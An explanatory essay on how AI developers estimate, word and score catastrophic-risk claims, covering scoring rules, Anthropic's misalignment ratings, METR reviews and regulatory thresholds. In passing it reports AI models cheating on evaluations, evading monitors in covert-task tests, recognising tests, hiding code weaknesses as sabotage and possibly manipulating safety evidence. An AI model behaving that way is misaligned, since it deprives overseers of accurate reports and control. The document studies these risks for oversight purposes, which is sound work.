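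Two arguments that rely on the same false assumption would fail together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. In February 2026, Anthropic listed these filters among the protections behind its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Testing how well the filters worked would not have revealed that some conversations never reached them. The users were contractors, so the gap probably added less risk than it would have in a public product.

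### Scoring past predictions

To find out how overconfident they are, developers have to write down predictions and check them later. A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty, and a good rule gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who believes an event has probability q but reports r, the expected penalty is

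q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²,

which is lowest when r equals q.

The Brier score only lightly penalizes understating a small probability. If someone believes a risk is 10% but reports 1%, their expected penalty rises from 0.090 to 0.098, or 9%. Their expected logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would rise by 44%. The logarithmic score therefore better discourages developers from reporting a small risk as almost zero.

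The weather forecasters are the best evidence that regular feedback improves calibration, though their events are also unusually repetitive. Where feedback is slower, Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, recommends widening new ranges by a factor based on past errors. Shlyakhter examined forecasts of American energy use in 1990. The forecasts made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large surprises were about as common. (The forecasters had not said how likely their ranges were to be right, so Shlyakhter assumed 68%.)

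An AI developer could use its past errors to adjust the ranges it predicts for benchmark scores. If its 95% ranges for past models had to be doubled to contain 95% of the results, it could double the range for the next model. This adjustment wouldn't account for new kinds of error, and a developer can't check its predictions of catastrophes against past results if those catastrophes have never happened.

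### Fixing the analysis in advance and outside review

People can also become overconfident by changing the standard after seeing the results. Feynman describes how this happened with the shuttle's engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period NASA wanted to approve. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, with no margin. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

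Medical researchers now have to register their main outcome before many kinds of trial begin. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

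Anthropic could have decided before its survey how to handle unclear answers and asked every participant the same follow-up questions. But a plan made in advance can also commit researchers to a mistake. If the plan had included the same answer options, the survey still could not have supported a "very low" rating.

An outside reviewer can catch mistakes of both kinds. METR found the miscounted answer in the survey and expected Anthropic to revise its report. It had already reviewed Anthropic's safety claims in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

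These cases show that reviewers can find errors, but not how many they miss. Reviewers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the survey. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing, but it wants future agreements to drop the general veto. Outside review also isn't routine yet. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had the power to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not done so.

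### Ranges that are too wide

Experts can also protect themselves by claiming to know less than they do. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions weather forecasters who would rather reveal less about how much they know. A developer who says the chance of a catastrophe is "somewhere between zero and 10%" will almost never be proved wrong, but hasn't told a regulator whether the model is safe enough to release.

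The interval score discourages forecasters from giving ranges that are too narrow or too wide. For a 95% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Suppose a model scores 75% on a benchmark. A forecast of 60% to 70% gets a penalty of 10 + 40 × 5 = 210, a forecast of 50% to 80% gets 30, and a forecast of 0% to 100% gets 100.

A long record can also reveal excessive caution. If a team's 95% ranges contain the true value in 100 out of 100 independent forecasts, the ranges are almost certainly too wide, because well-calibrated ranges would do that only 0.6% of the time.

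## Wording and reporting risk estimates

AI companies publish numbers for individual tests, but they usually describe the overall risk of a catastrophe in words such as "low". Readers have to guess what probability the company has in mind and how sure it is, and nobody can score a range that the company hasn't stated.

### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that a model with access to an important organisation's systems takes harmful actions on its own, such as tampering with safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely.

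| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | "low" |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They called the document a risk report instead of a safety case because they were not arguing that the risk was below a level fixed in advance. They were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, but they did not state how confident they were in the headline rating.

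In February, Anthropic rated four risks side by side. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it wrote "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which separates the level of risk from the uncertainty about it. For the other three, including misalignment, it gave only a level of risk.

It is also unclear which risk "very low" describes. Anthropic is most concerned about actions that would greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. Suppose that chance is 2% and a model's sabotage would raise it to 3%. If the sabotage has a 1% chance of happening, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe the 1% or the 1 in 10,000. Anthropic also considers both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, which could differ greatly.

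The April rating, "higher than for previous models", shows that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also much more capable and more often left to work alone. The company had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

The ratings "low" and "very low" are easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". (A system card is the technical report that a company publishes with a new model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 continued to use "very low" in June and July. The rating changed to "low" in August.

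### One word for likelihood and confidence

Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it made the August change because it had become more uncertain after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It believed, however, that its arguments "likely still supported" a lower rating.

That can be a sensible reason to raise a risk rating. In the earlier example of a possibly flawed argument, increasing the chance of a flaw from 1% to 5% raises the overall risk from about 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 2,000, even though the argument's own estimate stays at one in a million. Anthropic could therefore believe that its arguments supported "very low" and also that the risk was higher.

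The word "low" doesn't show which part changed. A reader who sees only the rating could conclude that the models had become more dangerous, or that Anthropic now knew less about them. The first problem would require safer models, while better tests might be enough to fix the second and lower the rating again without any change to the models.

Mowshowitz doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". The August assessment rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a flaw planted through the training data, as "low". The overall risk includes this one, so it should have been at least "low" whatever the incidents revealed. Anthropic might reply that "low" here is ordinary English and not a step on its scale, but nobody can settle the point without a definition of the steps. Mowshowitz also points out that the August report retroactively changed a February rating from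 "very low" to "low".

The misalignment rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 was still "low" in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating. He thought Anthropic's judgements about its risk categories mostly lead to good decisions, but called them "a function of vibes". He wanted the company to state what test results would have changed its answer on biological weapons.

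### The parts of the August assessment

The August report does break the misalignment risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic fills in these factors with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
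| Known | already observed | low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | very unlikely | no separate claim | somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | included in the next column | low | likely |

Two further claims deal with what the table leaves out: the claim that Anthropic has considered enough routes to catastrophe and the claim about engineered misalignment.

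Factoring the risk shows reviewers where they disagree, but factors expressed in words can't be multiplied. In the second row, for example, suppose such misalignment always leads to catastrophe unless safeguards stop it, and they stop it 60% of the time. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000. It would be alarming to call a 4% chance "low", but 1 in 25,000 might deserve "very low".

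Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" in that row by combining four lines of evidence, such as experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment. It judges that two of them make severe, widespread misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". The combined rating can validly be stronger than any single one. For example, an assessor might start at even odds, with each of the stronger lines alone reducing the chance to 30% and each of the weaker ones alone reducing it to 40%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 7.5%.

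But several of Anthropic's claims depend on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The four lines of evidence are therefore less independent than the calculation assumes, so the true figure should be higher than 7.5%.

Mowshowitz finds a related problem in the last column. If widespread misalignment remains unknown, the company has failed to detect it and probably wouldn't have stopped its effects either. Any estimate of the chance that safeguards work therefore has to assume that detection has failed, and "somewhat likely" seems too high in that case.

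Some of the evidence behind these verbal estimates is numerical. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, against the weaker monitor in use when it was released. Anthropic concluded that its claim about covert capabilities was not significantly weaker, so it kept the word "unlikely". Readers can't tell from this how high the success rate would have to be for Anthropic to change the word.

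### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, not how large the remaining risk is. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It later said, similarly, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra.

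"Cannot rule out" is a statement about confidence. It lets a company strengthen its safeguards because it is uncertain, without claiming that the model has become more dangerous. But the phrase could describe a 5% or a 95% chance that the model is over the threshold, and its meaning depends on how much evidence the company would require to rule something out.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability but not the critical level. The gap between the two is a safety margin for errors in the tests. Whether the margin is large enough depends on the size of those errors, which can't be determined from a report of "reached" or "not reached".

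Anthropic also uses thresholds. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it applied the safeguards for models that can.

### Scores without intervals

A threshold is only as informative as the score compared with it. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) criticizes system cards for generally giving single scores without intervals, even when the tests concern extreme risks. The criticism began with a 2024 article about OpenAI, and the statistician Andrew Gelman was asked why developers leave out the uncertainty.

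Gelman didn't know enough about the field to answer, but imagined that developers did report uncertainty in some settings. He recommended rerunning a model from different starting points, which gives an approximate lower bound on the part of the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the computation. He thought that going further requires modeling how the data came about. Bayesian methods do this explicitly with a likelihood, while resampling the data does it implicitly.

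Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied in a comment on Gelman's blog that there was no deep reason for leaving error bars out of published results. He blamed bad historical convention, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience, and said that OpenAI did measure error bars internally. He added that error bars are easy to misunderstand because even the sample size can be ambiguous, as in a test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 answers to each question, all from one trained model.

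For a model score of 80%, the 95% interval is 78% to 82% if all 1,500 answers are treated as independent, but about 74% to 86% if the model always answers a given question the same way. Neither interval covers how much the score would vary if OpenAI trained the model again, since there is only one model. This ambiguity is a reason to explain the interval rather than omit it, because a score reported alone is just as ambiguous and readers can't see that.

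Some cards have improved. The September 2026 card gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0 on Anthropic's overall capability index, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. Anthropic gets this interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as an ordinary confidence interval, because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. The index is more complicated than an average, so the factor may differ, but readers shouldn't assume that the reported range is equivalent to an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

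The same card has an example of an error that intervals usually don't include. When Anthropic updated the software for a test of virology knowledge, the ranking of two models reversed. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic reasonably didn't regard the differences as meaningful, but readers know about the reversal only because Anthropic published both sets of scores.

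Intervals matter most near a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. The estimate was for an internal model other than Mythos 5.2 but similar to it in capability. Readers who saw only the 1.9 would think that the company was below its threshold, but the range extends above 2, so the question is open.

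### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Verbal estimates of probability also cover a range, but readers interpret that range differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant that the odds of an attack were about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

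Readers have particular trouble with words for small probabilities. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, asked 120 heart patients how likely they were to get certain side effects. In European drug leaflets, "rare" means less than 1 in 1,000. Patients who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18% on average. Those who read a number instead put it at 2.1%, which was still far too high.

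Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome. A member of the public might therefore take a "very low" risk of catastrophe to be much larger than the company meant, though an engineer used to aircraft standards might take it to be much smaller.

Publishing a table of definitions isn't enough to make readers interpret probability terms as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the official probability terms of the American intelligence agencies. Without definitions, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. Linking to a table of definitions, or showing the definition when readers moved the mouse over a term, made little difference. Putting the numerical range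 in brackets right after the term raised the figure to 66%.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has worked on this problem for decades. Its guidance for authors since 2010 separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The likelihood scale has numerical definitions:

| Term | Probability |
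|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. They are not supposed to treat confidence as a probability. The panel's 2007 report defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to distinguish from likelihood.

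With two such scales, Anthropic could have kept its likelihood term in August and lowered only its confidence, for example from "high" to "medium", so that readers would have seen immediately what had changed.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of how people in 24 countries and 17 languages understood the IPCC's probability terms. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them tell the terms apart.

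The two scales also affect each other. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts who had written for the panel. They gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". This reading is natural, but it means that even these experts don't keep likelihood and confidence fully separate. Their ranges also only partly matched the official definitions.

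AI developers couldn't copy the likelihood scale unchanged, because its lowest category covers everything below 1%. Catastrophes with chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million would both be "exceptionally unlikely", yet a regulator would treat them very differently. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several more categories below 1%, each with its range printed beside it.

### What NIST and the European Union ask for

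In January 2026, NIST announced an initial public draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance describes practices for defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every evaluation objective. It could improve how developers produce and report the scores in a system card, but a rating such as "very low" also rests on expert judgement and monitoring, which are outside its scope.

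Signatories to the European Union's *Code of Practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk from the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's compliance framework is designed to meet the Code, among other rules. Signatories can express their estimates in numbers or words. The Code's examples include a single rating such as "moderate" and a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, so a developer could satisfy the rules on format without giving a numerical probability.

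The Code is more demanding about uncertainty. Signatories must leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability or a poor record for similar past assessments. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which explains why the risk is acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A description of such conditions would greatly help readers of Anthropic's ratings. But the public receives at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

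### A specimen statement

A better statement is possible with the methods already described. Suppose a developer claims that, after release, fewer than 1 in 100 determined attempts to get help with a cyber attack will succeed. Testers made 3,000 attempts, a number they had fixed in advance, and people read every transcript. The model gave the forbidden help once. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

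The developer assumes that real attackers will succeed at most five times as often as the testers did. The claim then holds if p, the failure probability in the test, is below 0.2%.

| Part of the statement | Frequentist version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of p | 0.03% (1 in 3,000) | 0.07% with a uniform prior, 0.09% with a sceptical one |
| Upper 95% limit on p | 0.16% (confidence limit) | 0.16% with the uniform prior, 0.19% with the sceptical one (credible limits) |
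| Prior | none | uniform; sceptical prior worth 400 earlier attempts with two failures |
| Support for p below 0.2% | if p were 0.2% or more, the chance of so few failures would be at most 1.7% | 98% probability with the uniform prior, 97% with the sceptical one |
| Untested assumptions | attackers succeed at most five times as often as testers; attempts are independent; safeguards stay the same after release | the same |
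| Confidence in the claim about release | medium, because only one team ran the tests and nobody has measured how much better attackers are | at least 77%, because outside reviewers give an 80% chance that the assumptions hold |

The 77% is the reviewers' 80% multiplied by the sceptical prior's 96.6%, and it is a minimum because the claim could still be true if an assumption failed. Readers who saw only the "97% probability" would be much too confident, since most of the doubt concerns the assumptions. The frequentist version has no equivalent calculation, so its last row gives a level in words and the reasons for it. A developer who preferred the frequentist version could still publish the reviewers' 80% beside it, labelled as a judgement.

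The row of assumptions should also include what the assessors had access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by explaining that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

Now suppose that an incident elsewhere shows that attackers are more inventive than anyone thought, and the reviewers cut their 80% to 50%. The developer's minimum confidence falls from 77% to 48%, but the estimate, the limit and the prior don't change. More attempts by the same testers would barely raise the 48%. To raise it much, the developer would have to find out how much better real attackers are than the testers.

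## How much evidence is enough

A developer may be able to claim 77% confidence or only 48%, but either way someone has to decide whether to release the model. That requires a rule for turning an uncertain risk into a decision, and reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

### Three rules and two models

Suppose a regulator allows at most 3 serious failures in 10,000 uses. An assessor is 99% sure that a model's failure probability p is 1 in 10,000, but sees a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 5%. The average of p is

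0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0006,

which is twice the limit. But the 95th percentile, the value that p has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, is 0.0001, well within the limit.

For a second model, the assessor assigns a 90% probability to p being 0.00001 and a 10% probability to it being 0.0005. The average is about 0.00006, a fifth of the limit, but the 95th percentile is 0.0005, which is over the limit.

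A stricter regulator might want the developer to rule out the danger. No test can do that completely, but if the regulator requires the chance of p being above the limit to be less than 0.1%, both models fail.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of p | 0.0001 (99%) or 0.05 (1%) | 0.00001 (90%) or 0.0005 (10%) |
| Average of p | 0.0006: fails | 0.00006: passes |
| 95th percentile of p | 0.0001: passes | 0.0005: fails |
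| Chance that p is above the limit | 1%: fails | 10%: fails |
| Clean trials needed to pass all three rules | 46 | 9,609 |

The average is the right figure for someone who wants to minimize total failures. If a regulator approved 100 models like the first and people used each one 10,000 times, about 500 of the roughly 600 failures would come from the one flawed model. That model doesn't affect the 95th percentile, which would be the same if the flaw made p 50% instead of 5%.

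However, the average depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of a flaw were 0.3% instead of 1%, the first model would pass. The average also treats 500 failures as 500 times as bad as one, which is too lenient if 500 failures at once would overwhelm the people handling them. Frequentists can't use the average, but they can compare an upper confidence limit with the regulator's number.

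The last row of the table is often more useful than the choice of rule. The first model's flaw would cause a failure in one use out of 20, so a short test would almost certainly expose it. The second model's possible flaw would cause failures a hundred times less often, so ruling it out takes far longer.

### Limits in older industries

Regulators in older industries often state the limit as a number, like the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two limits for the British nuclear industry. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

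Between those two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. On average it would save £100,000 a year, or £4 million over 40 years. The operator would normally have to install it even if it cost £5 million, because that is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £400 million.

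Engineers also set targets for individual parts of a system. The international standard IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels". A protective device that is rarely needed must fail less than once in 100 times at level 2, and less than once in 10,000 times at level 4. If a dangerous pressure surge occurs once every ten years, and the plant may have at most one resulting accident in 5,000 years, the relief valve may fail in at most one surge out of 500, which puts it at level 2.

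An AI developer could set the same target for a filter that screens a model's answers, and 1,497 trials without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 500. But attackers, unlike pressure surges in a valve, look for weak points, so the limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The system of two limits with a middle region is easier to apply to AI than the numbers are. A developer can rank safeguards by how much they seem to help and adopt the cheap ones without knowing the total risk. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, and this is also worth copying.

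Some industries compare a new system with existing ones instead. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. AI developers make similar comparisons when they assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors'. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each of 20 successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, each step looks small, but the final model is 6.7 times as risky as the original baseline.

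### Acceptance criteria for AI models

Most AI developers use capability thresholds instead of risk limits. These thresholds are easier to test against, but they leave out much of what determines the risk, such as the number of attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. If OpenAI published a number, it would also need a way to show that a model met it. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on capability thresholds and think later ones should move towards measuring risk directly.

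The European Union's Code of Practice also starts from capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why staying within the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

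The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a company's top acceptable tier ends at a benchmark score of 60%, and its past tests have underestimated what skilled users could achieve by up to 8 points. The company could set its limit at a measured score of 52%. A company without such a record would have to guess how large a margin it needs.

Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they set this limit in advance, so that they can't raise it when a release is due. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was to begin enforcing the legal duties underlying the code on August 2, 2026.

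Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) raises the standard of evidence as the danger grows. When sabotage by a model first becomes plausible, the developer's argument can be fairly simple and rely on the model's limited abilities. Once AI systems can automate research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. At that point, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", including a careful check on whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

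These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

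Anthropic also accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Without them, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its argument is strong enough.

### Who has to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it cannot release the model, but it can if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous.

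Buhl and colleagues think it is more efficient to make developers responsible for finding adequate safety practices, because developers know much more about their models than regulators do. Developers also choose most of the tests, and they gain nothing by running weak ones if the burden is on them. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, start from the premise that a government must justify restricting what people do. Both positions can be right about different decisions, since a company can hold itself to a standard that a government couldn't justify imposing.

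Anthropic has had evidence that was too weak to meet the burden of proof for either low or high risk. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company added safeguards as a precaution, and found that the uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

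Precautions are easier to justify when they sacrifice less of a model's benefit. In the earlier example, where the harm from a dangerous model is ten times the benefit of a safe one, withholding the model is better than releasing it once the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. If safeguards would reduce a safe model's benefit by 5% and prevent all of the harm from a dangerous one, they are worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.5%. A developer who puts the chance at 2% should therefore add the safeguards, even though 2% wouldn't justify withholding the model.

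At a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, 49 out of every 50 such precautions will be unnecessary. Together, those 49 false alarms lose about 2.5 times the benefit of one safe model, while the one dangerous model would do harm equal to ten times that benefit. A good policy would therefore produce a long run of false alarms, so such a run doesn't by itself show that the developer is too cautious.

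False alarms deny help to people with legitimate uses for the model. myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report, says that Anthropic's stricter safeguards now limit access to many biology questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The company had judged older models such as Claude Opus 4 far below the danger threshold, and said it could not give the same assurance for its current ones. If such safeguards blocked 30% of a model's benefit instead of 5%, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 3% to justify them.

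Requiring developers to rule out every danger would remove this balancing. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, and that relying on one may create a false sense of safety. A regulator who insisted on certainty would either block every model or accept arguments that only sound certain.

### Weeks without a major incident

A developer can also learn about a model's risks by releasing it. Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which rated the misalignment risk "very low but not negligible", after launching the model. METR began its official review on February 11, 2026, and wrote separate reviews of that day's version of the report and a March 3 revision.

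METR (2026) agreed with the overall rating in both reviews, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, shows why this mattered. METR agreed with three of Anthropic's four main claims but was "uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessors. METR expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and misbehaviour it knew of made it doubt whether the assessment had caught everything. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

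METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks. The public record partly filled this gap, because many people were trying the model on difficult work, and anyone who got it to do the job of a whole research team would have had good reason to publicise it.

The lack of major incidents is weaker evidence. If major incidents happen at random at a steady rate, four weeks without one gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of 3 ÷ (4/52), or about 39 a year. A model that caused one major incident a year on average would get through four weeks without one 93% of the time.

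For sabotage, even this calculation is optimistic because it assumes people would notice each incident at once. In one of the routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report, a model hides weaknesses in code that would help a later, misaligned model. A model could do this in the first week without causing visible damage for a year.

The evidence from public use came too late to justify the decision to release the model, and the rating for automated research has the same problem. A release with a 10% chance of disaster would look justified afterwards nine times out of ten. The record of public use can help justify keeping the model available, and it is some evidence about similar models. METR was assessing the risk in March, so it was right to use everything known by then. But to judge whether the launch was reasonable, a reader needs to know what METR would have concluded on launch day, and METR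 says only that it would have been less confident.

Anthropic's handling of a later case fits this reasoning. After finding the gap in its biological filters, it rechecked the contractors' conversations. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an Argentine news report, says that the check flagged 1,197 conversations and that Anthropic found no clear case of significant help towards a weapon. The company raised its risk rating anyway, because a protection it had counted on had been missing for months.

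The EU Code lists releasing a model in stages as one possible safeguard. Experience after release can help justify a staged release if the developer states in advance what would make it halt the release. This works if early failures would do limited harm and the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded it.

### When more evidence is worth the delay

Waiting for another test makes sense only if the result could change the decision. Keep the same stakes, counting the benefit of a safe model as one unit and the harm from a dangerous one as ten. As before, a safe model fails once in 10,000 uses and a dangerous one once in 100, but this developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth

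0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 units on average,

and withholding it is worth nothing, so without further evidence the developer should release.

The developer could first run 299 trials and release only if there are no failures. A safe model passes with probability 97% and a dangerous one with probability 5%, so this plan is worth

0.95 × 0.97 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.90 units.

The test therefore adds about 0.45 units. If each month of delay subtracts 0.05 units, the developer should be willing to wait up to about nine months for the result. The table shows the same calculation for other starting beliefs.

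| Chance of danger before the test | Best decision without the test | If the model passes | If the model fails | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | release | release | release | 0 |
| 5% | release | release | withhold | 0.45 |
| 50% | withhold | release | withhold | 0.24 |
| 95% | withhold | withhold | withhold | 0 |

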